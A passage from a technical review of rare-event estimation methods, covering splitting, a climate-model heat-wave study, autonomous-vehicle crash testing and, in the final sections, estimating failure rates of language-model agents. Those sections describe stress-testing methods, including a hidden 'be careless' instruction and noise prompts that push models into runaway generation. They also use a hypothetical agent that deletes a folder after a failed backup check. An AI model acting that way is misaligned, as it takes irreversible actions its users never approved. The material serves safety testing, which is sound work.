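which chemists call the committor. In the toy agent it depends on the number of slips and the number of steps left. It is 7.7% for a run with four slips after 12 steps, and zero for a run with its first slip at step 17.

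Lagnoux and Lezaud make this precise by dividing the variance of the estimate into two sums. The first comes from chance in whether each copy reaches the next level, and it produces the toy agent's 9% error. The second comes from differences in $h$ among the runs that enter the same level, and it accounts for the increase to 13%. When every level is a set of states with equal $h$, the second sum is zero but the first remains.

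Cérou and colleagues have a similar result for the adaptive algorithm, for processes that move continuously. As the number of walkers $N$ grows,

$$N\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \;\to\; \ln\frac{1}{p} + \frac{2}{p^2}\int_p^1 V(u)\,u\,du,$$

where $V(u)$ is the variance of $h$ among runs as they enter the level that a fraction $u$ of ordinary runs reach. With the ideal score, $V$ is zero everywhere and only the logarithm remains. A 10% error then takes about 1,400 walkers for a one-in-a-million event and 2,100 for a one-in-a-billion event. Including the replacements, that means about 20,000 and 45,000 runs, most of them partial. Direct sampling would take 100 million and 100 billion.

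A tester who knew the ideal score $h$ would already know $p$, because $p$ is the value of $h$ at the starting state. The same problem arises with the ideal proposal in importance sampling, which is built from $h$. Splitting requires less precise knowledge of $h$, because only the order in which the score ranks the states matters. Any score that increases whenever $h$ does gives the same adaptive algorithm. Bréhier and colleagues suggest using earlier rounds of splitting to bring the score closer to $h$ in later rounds.

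### Right on average, usually too low

A poor score leaves the method unbiased, but it can make almost every individual estimate too low. Bréhier and colleagues demonstrate this with a particle that moves at random in a landscape with two deep valleys, joined by an upper and a lower path. The particle starts near the bottom of one valley, and the rare event is reaching the other valley before falling back. In one of their settings, the probability of this is about 1.7 in a billion, and about 70% of successful journeys take the upper path.

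They repeated the algorithm two million times with 100 walkers, using the particle's horizontal position as the score. In 98% of the repetitions that gave a non-zero estimate, all the successful walkers had taken the lower path, and these estimates averaged 0.55 in a billion, a third of the true value. In about one repetition in 1,250, all the successful walkers had taken the upper path, and the estimates averaged 2,300 in a billion. These few estimates accounted for about three-quarters of the overall average. Under this score, few walkers are on the upper path at the early levels, so selection usually eliminates them before their better chance of success becomes apparent.

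Scoring by distance from the starting valley split the repetitions about evenly between the two paths, and the confidence interval for the upper path's probability was about 80 times narrower. In another landscape, Bréhier and colleagues found that four scores did equally well when there was only one path. When they reshaped the landscape to have two paths, the horizontal score became far worse than the others, although the probability being estimated was about the same. Having several paths caused the problem, as it did for importance sampling.

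Specialists call this apparent bias, because a tester with a modest number of estimates sees a consistent but wrong answer with a narrow error bar. In a setting with a rarer event, the confidence intervals for three scores didn't overlap even after six million repetitions per score. The method is unbiased for any score, so such a disagreement means that at least one score needs many more repetitions.

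Some of this skew remains even with the ideal score when there are too few walkers. Bréhier and colleagues give a formula for the limit in which the event gets rarer as the population grows. It implies that the median estimate is about $p^{1/(2N)}$ times the true probability $p$, where $N$ is the number of walkers. As a rough guide, the median estimate for a one-in-a-billion event would be 35% of the true value with 10 walkers and 90% with 100.

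A small population also loses variety. In one example, all 20 final walkers descended from only two of the original ones. These 20 failures had only two different beginnings, so we could learn little from them about how failures tend to start.

### Heat waves in a climate model

Climate models are a good test of a method that doesn't need probabilities, since nobody can write down the probability of a particular summer's weather. *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet, 2017) studies how often the average temperature over Western Europe stays at least 2°C above normal for 90 days. The model it uses, Plasim, has about 100,000 variables. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 years produced one such heat wave.

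Their algorithm follows a few hundred simulated atmospheres in parallel, starting from independent weather states. Every eight days it computes for each one the weight

$$W = \frac{e^{\theta s}}{\text{average of } e^{\theta s} \text{ over all the atmospheres}},$$

where $s$ is the temperature excess accumulated over those eight days and $\theta$ sets how strongly to favour heat. An atmosphere with weight $W$ gets $W$ copies on average, so hot ones multiply and cool ones disappear. Plasim is deterministic, and identical copies would stay identical, so the algorithm also changes the surface pressure of each copy by less than one part in 10,000. The atmosphere is chaotic enough for the copies to drift apart.

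The surviving histories are distributed as if the climate had been exponentially tilted, with accumulated heat as the quantity $s(x)$. Copying produces this tilt without altering the model or requiring the probability of any history. Each history's importance weight depends only on its accumulated heat and on averages the algorithm has already computed.

With a strong enough tilt, one experiment produced several hundred of the 2°C heat waves using a fraction of the computation needed for the 1,000-year simulation. Six experiments with different tilts, which simulated about 1,100 years in total, gave estimates for heat waves so extreme that they occur only once every one to ten million years. Ragone and colleagues estimate that the method was more than 1,000 times as efficient as direct simulation. *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019), a follow-up,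 gives a factor of 100 to 1,000.

These estimates agreed with the ordinary simulation for heat waves that recur every 10 to 300 years, but there was nothing to compare them with for rarer ones. They also come from a simplified model in permanent July, with no difference between day and night, so their accuracy for the real Europe also depends on the model. Accumulated temperature is a natural score for a long heat wave, but Ragone and colleagues expect finding suitable scores for other kinds of extreme weather to be one of the main difficulties. The strength of the tilt, $\theta$, also needs care, because the follow-up explains that the standard formula for choosing it holds only for averages over very long periods and breaks down over the weeks or months that a heat wave lasts.

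## How autonomous-vehicle testing uses these estimators

Engineers can use importance sampling to test autonomous vehicles because researchers can fit explicit probabilities to the way people drive. The rare event is a crash, or a near miss that stands in for one, and the reference distribution is ordinary traffic.

### The mileage problem

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to establish their fatality rate by direct sampling. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below that. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the fleet killed people at the human rate, estimating that rate to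 within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Injuries and crashes are more frequent. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury or crash would be enough to show that a vehicle does no worse. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) note in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that changing the vehicle's configuration may mean restarting the test.

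*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) describes two common alternatives that are much quicker but don't give a crash rate. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, tests emergency braking on a fixed set of scenarios. These tests are repeatable, but manufacturers can tune their cars to them. Other testers search for the scenarios that a vehicle handles worst. Like red teaming, this finds weaknesses without measuring how often they would cause a crash.

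### From recorded lane changes to a crash rate

Zhao and colleagues wanted to estimate how often an automated car would run into a slower car that cuts in front of it. Their data came from a programme that recorded 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for more than two years. Cameras on 98 of the cars measured the distance to other vehicles and detected 403,581 lane changes. The model used only the roughly 173,600 lane changes in which the gap was closing.

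The model describes each cut-in by the other car's speed, the gap $R$ between the two cars, and the time to collision, $TTC$, all measured when the other car crosses the lane marking. $TTC$ is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of four seconds. Short gaps and short times are the dangerous ones, so Zhao and colleagues modelled $1/R$ and $1/TTC$, which puts the dangerous cases in the upper tail of each distribution. They fitted a Pareto distribution to $1/R$ and an exponential distribution to $1/TTC$, with a mean that depends on the other car's speed. At any given speed, $1/R$ and $1/TTC$ were close to independent.

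Each simulated test draws the three numbers and calculates the automated car's speed from them. The other car then keeps a constant speed, while the automated car responds with cruise control and an emergency-braking routine modelled on a 2011 Volvo. Nothing else is random, so the three numbers determine the outcome.

The proposal draws $1/R$ and $1/TTC$ from exponential distributions with adjustable means. Raising the mean of an exponential distribution is a case of exponential tilting. A test with values $r$ and $t$ for the two quantities has the weight

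$$w = \frac{f_R(r)\,f_T(t)}{f_R^*(r)\,f_T^*(t)},$$

where $f$ stands for the fitted distributions and $f^*$ for the proposal. The other car's speed has the same distribution in both, so it cancels. A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail than any exponential one, so a very short gap could have a very large weight. The model limits this by excluding gaps under 10 centimetres.

Zhao and colleagues chose the means with the cross-entropy method, separately for low, medium and high speeds. In each round they simulated 100 lane changes for conflicts, in which the automated car comes too close to the other car, and 500 for crashes. For conflicts, the method shortened the gaps and left the times to collision almost unchanged from the data. For crashes, it shortened the times to collision and left the gaps almost unchanged, because the emergency brakes respond to time to collision.

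The researchers ran each simulation until they had 80% confidence that the estimate was within 20% of the true rate. For conflicts, this took 364 tests with the proposal distribution and 5,900 with ordinary cut-ins, and the two estimates agreed. Reaching that precision in 5,900 tests implies that about 0.7% of ordinary cut-ins lead to a conflict.

The paper's headline figure is much larger, a speed-up of 2,770 for conflicts, because it compares miles driven. In the recorded data, a car drove an average of 7.64 miles between cut-ins with a closing gap, and the simulation skips that driving. Importance sampling contributed a factor of about 16 to the speed-up, and skipping the driving contributed about 170. A tester who started every run at a cut-in could get the same factor of 170 with direct sampling if they knew how often cut-ins occur. Here that frequency comes from the recorded data, but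 a tester who builds a dangerous state by hand usually doesn't know how often that state occurs.

The speed-up for crashes was a factor of 11,700. The figure of 47 million miles for ordinary driving implies that about seven in a million cut-ins end in a crash. If the crash simulations covered about the same distance per test as the conflict simulations, importance sampling contributed a factor of about 70 to the speed-up.

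The speed-up for estimating injuries was a factor of 18,600. Here Zhao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result with the probability of at least moderate injury, which rises with impact speed. The estimator is otherwise the same, and each crash contributes its weight times that probability.

### Testing a whole driving system

Describing several cars interacting over a stretch of road takes more than three numbers. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated six vehicles, including the one under test, on about 2 km of a Californian motorway. It tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar (laser range-finding) and one that also used rendered camera images to steer. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold at any point.

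Neural networks drove the other five cars. They were trained on recordings of real motorway traffic, using a method in which one network drives and another is trained to distinguish its driving from a human's. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several such drivers and used the differences between them to fit a normal distribution over the 404 parameters in the network's last layer. Each draw from this distribution gives a slightly different way of driving. These parameters, together with the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, gave the problem about 500 dimensions.

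The proposal changes only the distribution of the numbers drawn before the run starts, so the probabilities of the driver networks' later decisions cancel in the importance weight. The cross-entropy search could move the mean of each network parameter by at most 0.01, which kept the importance weights computable and the driving reasonably human.

For the lidar system, 1.3 million ordinary runs gave an estimated probability of danger of 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs each, the proposal gave an estimate of 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9, and ordinary sampling gave 20 with a standard error of 14.1. Across the thresholds and both systems, the proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling.

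These comparisons exclude the runs used to search for the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs for the lidar system. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for direct sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.5 in a million, half as large. The camera-based system needed a much smaller search, 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, because the settings tuned on the lidar system also worked there. The search is more worthwhile when one proposal is used for several estimates, as it was for the different thresholds.

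The proposal made accidents more likely by boxing in the tested car and raising the speed of the cars behind it by 20%. It also produced many sideswipes, which O'Kelly and colleagues attribute to their danger measure. The measure takes distances from the centre of the tested car, so contact at the side gives a shorter time to collision than contact at the front or back. A different measure would have produced different failures and a different failure rate.

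### Altering one car at a time

On longer drives, the proposal has to alter some of the other drivers' decisions, and the weight becomes a product with one ratio per altered decision. If each altered decision makes the average squared weight 10% larger, it is 1.6 times as large after five altered decisions and more than $10^{41}$ times as large after 1,000. Earlier methods avoided this growth by simulating only a few seconds of driving with one or two other cars.

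Feng, Yan and colleagues instead simulated continuous driving and altered very few of the decisions, because most crashes involve few vehicles for a short time. In 2018, 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic came from crashes with one or two vehicles. In their simulation, the cars around the tested vehicle normally behave as recorded drivers do. At selected moments, the simulation raises the chance that the car posing the greatest challenge to the tested vehicle makes a dangerous move. The unaltered decisions cancel in the weight.

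To model ordinary traffic, they took data from the same Ann Arbor programme and another Michigan project, keeping only motorway driving in daylight on dry roads. For each combination of speeds and distances, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. The simulated cars draw their actions from these frequencies once a second.

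Feng, Yan and colleagues identified the most dangerous car by using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, to estimate how much each possible move would endanger the tested vehicle. Testers usually don't know how that vehicle will respond, so the training used stand-in models of it. A poor stand-in makes the proposal less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every dangerous move remains possible. For two simulated driving systems, the altered traffic gave the same accuracy as ordinary traffic in several orders of magnitude less test time.

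*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2023) leaves the choice of when to intervene to a neural network. At each step, the network sets the probability of one dangerous move by the most threatening car, and the car's other moves share the remaining probability in their usual proportions. Suppose a real driver would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the network sets the chance at 10%. A crash after the cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and a run that continues without the cut-in has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. Further interventions multiply the weight by similar ratios.

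Feng, Sun and colleagues derived the training reward from the variance of the estimate, so that a network with a higher reward needs fewer tests. When the network learned from runs it had influenced, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. The toy agent's 90% slip rate caused a similar error. Training on data collected with a fixed proposal instead gave accurate estimates.

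The table gives the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
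| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The 400-metre case has the best independent check, because the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. Those tests produced about 37 crashes, or 0.158 per million tests. The altered traffic produced about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million tests. After weighting, their total rate, types and severities matched those in ordinary traffic within the precision of the comparison. With 37 ordinary crashes, that precision is about 16% for the total rate and worse for each type. The same altered traffic, without retraining, also gave an accurate estimate for a second simulated driving system about 1,000 times faster.

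The track tests put a real Lincoln running open-source driving software among virtual cars that reacted to it, at the American Center for Mobility's motorway track and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Nobody could drive the 25 million ordinary tests needed to check the result. The stopping rule also relies on an error bar computed from 156 runs or fewer, which would be no wider if those runs missed a kind of crash.

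### Test facilities and regulators

The same group's simulations of Mcity use recorded traffic from real roads. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record how cars and pedestrians move, with more intersections planned.

In 2021, Feng, Yan and colleagues knew of no agreed procedure for testing how well an autonomous vehicle drives, and noted that American federal safety standards covered a car's components and design but not its driving. More recent work still draws on both ordinary scenario tests and rare-event methods. For example, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites the scenario-based assessment of TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, alongside the 2021 and 2023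 studies. It also cites the Mcity ABC test, a concept for assessing highly automated vehicles, and TeraSim, a simulator meant to uncover unforeseen unsafe events.

### What made reweighting possible

Several features of the driving problem made these results possible:

- The model of ordinary traffic gives an explicit probability for everything that the proposal alters. Zhao and colleagues had two fitted curves, O'Kelly and colleagues a normal distribution over network parameters, and Feng, Yan and colleagues a table of frequencies. None of them needed probabilities for the tested vehicle, which they could treat as a black box.
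- The proposal alters few variables, which stops the weights from varying too much. The 500-dimensional problem of O'Kelly and colleagues is an exception, and it had the smallest gain.
- Danger has a physical measure. Gaps and times to collision can be calculated at every moment, and they show which ordinary runs came close to a crash. Such measures also guided the search for proposals and the choice of which car to alter.
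- Each run is short, at most a few seconds for a cut-in and a 25 km trip in the longest simulation. Danger on the road also tends to develop within seconds, so even the long trip needs few altered decisions.
- Simulation is cheap enough to train a proposal and sometimes to check the result by direct sampling. The camera-based system of O'Kelly and colleagues ran about 15 times slower than the lidar system, which forced them to use fewer runs.

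The cut-in study had all of these features. Its conditions were also the most restricted, with one other car and one kind of manoeuvre.

### Errors that reweighting can't remove

All of these methods estimate the crash rate in the modelled traffic, and more runs only bring the estimate closer to that rate. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warn that dangerous behaviour by other drivers can have a probability of about one in a million, so even a small absolute error in the model could be fatal. If the model makes a dangerous cut-in half as likely as it really is, it also halves the estimated rate of crashes that start that way.

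In the cut-in study, Zhao and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution fitted their $1/TTC$ data about as well as an exponential one, with a difference of 0.23% on a standard measure of fit, and chose the exponential for simplicity. The two distributions can be almost identical for ordinary driving but far apart in the tail, where crashes occur. For example, an exponential distribution exceeds twice its mean 13.5% of the time, and a Pareto distribution with the same mean and an illustrative shape parameter of 0.1 does so 13.4% of the time. But the Pareto distribution is 34 times as likely to exceed 12 times the mean.

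Feng, Yan and colleagues checked their traffic model by simulating about 20,000 km of driving. The distributions of speeds and gaps closely matched the recorded ones, while two standard traffic models gave unnatural distributions. However, at the human rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes in 20,000 km is about 0.02, so a check of that size can confirm ordinary behaviour but not the frequency of the behaviour that causes crashes.

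O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the estimated crash rate is only meaningful if the traffic model is accurate. They argue that when the model is wrong, the method still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently and ranks them by their probability under the model. This is a good reason to use the method to find faults to fix, but it does not support using it to estimate a crash rate.

Reweighting also lets testers check, without new simulations, how much the estimated crash rate depends on the traffic model. They can recompute each saved run's weight with a different traffic model in the numerator, such as the Pareto distribution for $1/TTC$. If the estimate changes by a factor of ten, the data haven't determined the crash rate. The saved runs must include enough of the crashes that would be common under the new model, or a few very large weights will dominate the new estimate.

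The simulator can be wrong about the road as well as the drivers. Feng, Sun and colleagues used a real car on a test track, which removes errors in modelling the car's steering, brakes and software. The surrounding cars are still virtual and follow the fitted model. The study covers road layout and moving vehicles but not weather, and Feng, Sun and colleagues suggest adding conditions like weather by collecting more data. O'Kelly and colleagues still regard real-world testing as in some sense the gold standard.

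Altering only one car at a time also has a drawback for crashes with three or more vehicles, which account for the 8.5% of fatal injuries outside the 91.5% figure. The simulation can still produce crashes that require two other drivers to misbehave at the same moment, but the second driver does so only at the natural rate, so these crashes will be scarce in the sample and have larger weights. Feng, Sun and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the method to several cars.

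Rare data also make it hard to train the proposal, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. A neural network learns by using a batch of examples to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Suppose that only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples contain useful information, and the rest contribute noise that averages out to zero. Liu and Feng prove that a gradient estimated from all the examples then has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of one estimated from the useful examples alone. For a one-in-a-million event, this is a factor of a million. The proof assumes that useful and useless examples have gradients of similar size, which Liu and Feng consider realistic early in training.

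Feng, Sun and colleagues trained only on moments when a crash was possible within about the next second. In a test where a network was trained to cause a crash by controlling the eight cars nearest the vehicle under test, this excluded 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

The method depends on recognising the critical moments. Liu and Feng point out that the network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. Critical moments may also be separated by uneventful ones. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the tested vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into its path. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between put the two moves next to each other in the training data, making it easier for the network to learn that the first had led to the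 crash.

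## Which probability is being estimated when the system is a language model

In the driving studies, the tested vehicle could stay a black box because researchers had fitted probabilities to the traffic around it. Someone testing a language model can usually see the probability the model computes for every token it could write next, but has no formula for what users will ask or how a web server will respond.

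### Three sources of randomness

An agent's run has three sources of randomness: the input, the model's choice of tokens, and the environment. The input covers the request, the person sending it, and the starting situation, including files, memory and instructions. The environment is the tools, websites and programs that reply to the agent. For example, a search engine may return different results each time, and a server may time out. The calculation treats any messages the user sends during the run like replies from a tool.

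If an action $a$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ and follows the history $h$, the model's probability for it is

$$p(a \mid h) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1}).$$

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses this product as the probability of a whole response to a fixed prompt. The tester has to use the probabilities that the deployed system samples from, after adjustments such as temperature, which raises or lowers the probability of the most likely tokens.

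It matters which of the three sources makes a failure rare. A rate of one in a million could mean that every request carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one request in a million causes the failure every time and the others never do. Drawing a new request for every run gives the same rate for both systems. Testing a single request thoroughly would find the right rate if the risk is spread evenly, but would almost certainly give zero if it is concentrated in a few requests. The remedies differ too, since blocking dangerous requests only works if the risk is concentrated in them.

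### Why the environment's probabilities cancel

Write $D(x)$ for the probability of starting situation $x$, $p$ for the target model's probabilities and $E$ for the environment's. A complete run then has the probability

$$P(\text{run}) = D(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid h_t)\,E(e_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the tester replaces the target model with an altered one, whose probabilities are $q$, and changes nothing else. The same run now has the probability

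$$Q(\text{run}) = D(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(a_t \mid h_t)\,E(e_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Dividing the first expression by the second removes $D$ and every $E$:

$$w = \frac{P(\text{run})}{Q(\text{run})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(a_t \mid h_t)}{q(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Each action's ratio is a product of token ratios. The tester computes the weight by feeding the recorded run through both models and comparing the probabilities they assign to each token the agent wrote.

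For example, suppose an agent should check a backup before deleting a folder. The target model runs the check with probability 0.5 and the altered model with probability 0.4. The backup server returns an error with some unknown probability $u$. After an error, the target model deletes the folder anyway once in 10,000 times, and the altered model does so once in 50. A run with a check, an error and a deletion has the weight

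$$\frac{0.5 \times u \times 0.0001}{0.4 \times u \times 0.02} = 0.00625,$$

whatever $u$ is.

Reinforcement-learning researchers use the same identity for off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one decision rule would perform from data collected with another. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight of a trajectory as this product of ratios. The environment may hold information that the agent never sees, such as the contents of a database. The environment's probabilities still cancel if it responds to the same sequence of actions with the same probabilities whichever model is acting.

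If nothing can undo a failure once it has happened, the tester can drop the ratios for all later tokens, because they average 1 over the possible continuations. This leaves the estimate unbiased and can't make it noisier. It is a form of per-decision importance sampling, which *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) credits to Precup and co-authors (2000). Long runs remain difficult because the variance from individual steps multiplies, a problem that Liu, Li and colleagues named the curse of horizon in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018).

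The cancellation makes the weight computable, but it doesn't make rare replies from the environment any more common. Suppose the backup server returns an error once in 100,000 requests. With the one-in-10,000 chance of deletion after an error, the failure occurs in one in a billion runs that include the check. Even a model altered to delete the folder after every error would need about 100,000 checks to produce one failure. If the tester knows the server's real error rate, for example from its logs, they can inject errors artificially, say in one request out of ten, and multiply the weight by the ratio of the real rate to the injected one, 0.0001.

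### Where the cancellation fails

If the tester draws starting situations from a different distribution $D'$, the weight keeps a factor of $D(x)/D'(x)$, and nobody can evaluate $D$ for real users. The ratio is sometimes available anyway. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a developer's logged conversations as risky, and a tester draws half of the starting points from those. Each flagged conversation then has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and each of the others has a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$, so the tester doesn't need to know how likely any conversation was. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) suggests this kind of skewing for future versions of OpenAI's deployment simulation, which currently samples logged conversations directly and would probably miss a one-in-10-million failure in a million samples. Skewing can only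 change how often the logged situations appear, so it gives no probability to a kind of request that nobody has yet made.

If the reference distribution is one fixed prompt, a run that starts from a different prompt has zero probability under it, so its weight is zero. If the reference distribution covers many prompts, changing how they are sampled adds the factor $D(x)/D'(x)$ to the weight. The exception is a hidden instruction, such as "be careless", which a tester can add and treat as part of the altered model $q$. The weight is then the probability of the agent's tokens without the instruction divided by their probability with it. This works only if the rest of the system never sees the instruction. If the agent copies it into a notes file, it has written text that the target model would almost never write, and the run's weight will be close to zero.

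**Hidden probabilities.** Some commercial interfaces return only finished text. Without the target model's token probabilities there is no numerator. A system that shows the answer but hides the reasoning before it poses a related problem, because the probability of the answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it:

$$p(\text{answer}) = \sum_{z} p(z, \text{answer}).$$

A tester with access to the reasoning doesn't need this sum, because the ratio for the reasoning and the answer together is a valid weight. That weight is noisier than the ratio for the answer alone, which is an average of the full ratios over the possible reasoning. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) approximates the probability of the final output so that an ordinary program doesn't get a tiny probability just because the model reached it by an unusual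 route. Splitting avoids the problem by sampling only from the original model, as Liu and colleagues do.

Altering the model can change how its environment behaves. An agent may start copies of itself to handle parts of a task, and if these copies use the altered model, their tokens need likelihood ratios too. The same applies if the altered model plays the user or judges the result. Timing can also matter, for instance if the altered model is slower and a website logs it out.

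### Choosing a reference distribution

The easiest way to avoid the unknown $D$ is to fix the prompt. Yang et al. and Dorman et al. both do this, so every probability they need comes from the model. Yang et al. allow the fixed prompt to be harmless or hostile, and acknowledge that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs. Estimating such an average requires drawing prompts from some distribution.

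Some researchers instead specify a formal distribution over inputs. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025) draw inputs at random from such a distribution and estimate how often the model's most probable next token is a particular one. The input determines which token is most probable, so the probability comes entirely from the random choice of input.

Another approach is to assume a mixture of users. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) multiply the rate of successful attacks on a model by an assumed share of hostile users, and describe this as scaling rather than a model of how users behave. The estimate is proportional to the assumed share, so if the real share is ten times the assumed one, the real rate is ten times the estimate.

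### Prompts made from random noise

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, invent a prompt distribution and use subset simulation to estimate failure rates under it. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the text of the target model's responses, so it also works through a commercial interface. A second language model, the surrogate, supplies the vocabulary. Language models represent each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding, and RARETRAP uses the surrogate's embeddings to turn random numbers into text:

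1. Draw 200 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and call the list $z$.
2. For each of the 40 positions in the prompt, rotate $z$ by an amount specific to that position and convert the result into a point in the embedding space.
3. Choose the token whose embedding is closest to that point.
4. Join the 40 tokens into text and send it to the target model.

The point for position $\ell$ is

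$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2}\,Q\,R_\ell\,z,$$

where $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's embeddings, $R_\ell$ is the rotation, and $Q$ places the 200 numbers in the much larger embedding space. The researchers draw $Q$ and the rotations at random once and then keep them fixed. Each prompt has a definite probability, namely the chance that a normal draw of $z$ lands in the region that produces it. Nobody has to calculate this probability, because the Markov chain moves $z$ rather than the text, and the density of $z$ is simple. Nothing in the procedure makes the 40 tokens form a sentence.

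The study looks at two ways in which a model can waste computing resources. Over-generation means a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Degenerate repetition uses the score

$$r = 1 - D_2 D_3 D_4,$$

where $D_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-token sequences that are distinct, and counts a response as a failure if $r$ is at least 0.99. A response reaches this threshold if, for example, about 21% of its sequences are distinct at each of the three lengths. Both scores are also numbers that grow as the behaviour gets worse, so they can serve as the score function for splitting.

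RARETRAP begins with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them cause the failure, it reports their share and stops. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 and sets a threshold that keeps the worst 10%. It then runs a Markov chain from each of these 100 prompts to generate 900 new ones above the threshold. It repeats these last two steps until the threshold reaches the failure level, so a run with four levels takes 3,700 queries.

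The study's claim that the method works with as few as 200 evaluations therefore applies only when at least 10% of the sampled prompts cause the failure, and in those cases the method is ordinary direct sampling. This happened in 16 of the 40 combinations of open-weight model (one with published parameters), surrogate and behaviour. At a failure rate of exactly 10%, 200 samples give a relative error of 21%.

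The tests covered ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the estimated probability of over-generation for eight open-weight models, with two choices of surrogate.

| Target model | Target as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
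| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and so the quantity being estimated. For the Nemotron model the estimate fell by a factor of nearly 60, while for Mistral it rose nearly fivefold. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the same surrogate to compare models, but the size of the difference still depends on which surrogate is used. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to repeat itself under one common surrogate and seven times as likely under another. The method for converting noise into tokens also affects the result. For the same 100 draws of $z$, the median response from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was more than 20,000 tokens long with RARETRAP's own conversion and 592 with a simpler one that ignored the structure of the embeddings.

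For the open-weight models, the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the prompts were the only source of randomness. They reached GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Amazon's Bedrock service with the provider's default random sampling, so those estimates also reflect randomness in the model's output. At its "xhigh" reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 over-generated for 1.3% of prompts, nearly always because it spent the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. The estimate for Sonnet at high reasoning effort was 3.4 in 10,000. Direct sampling with the same 3,700 queries would have produced about one failure.

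The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Sonnet. If none of the blocked prompts counted as a failure, the failure rate among unblocked prompts was about one in 800. The reported figure is therefore for the model and the filter together, which is reasonable if the filter is also used in deployment.

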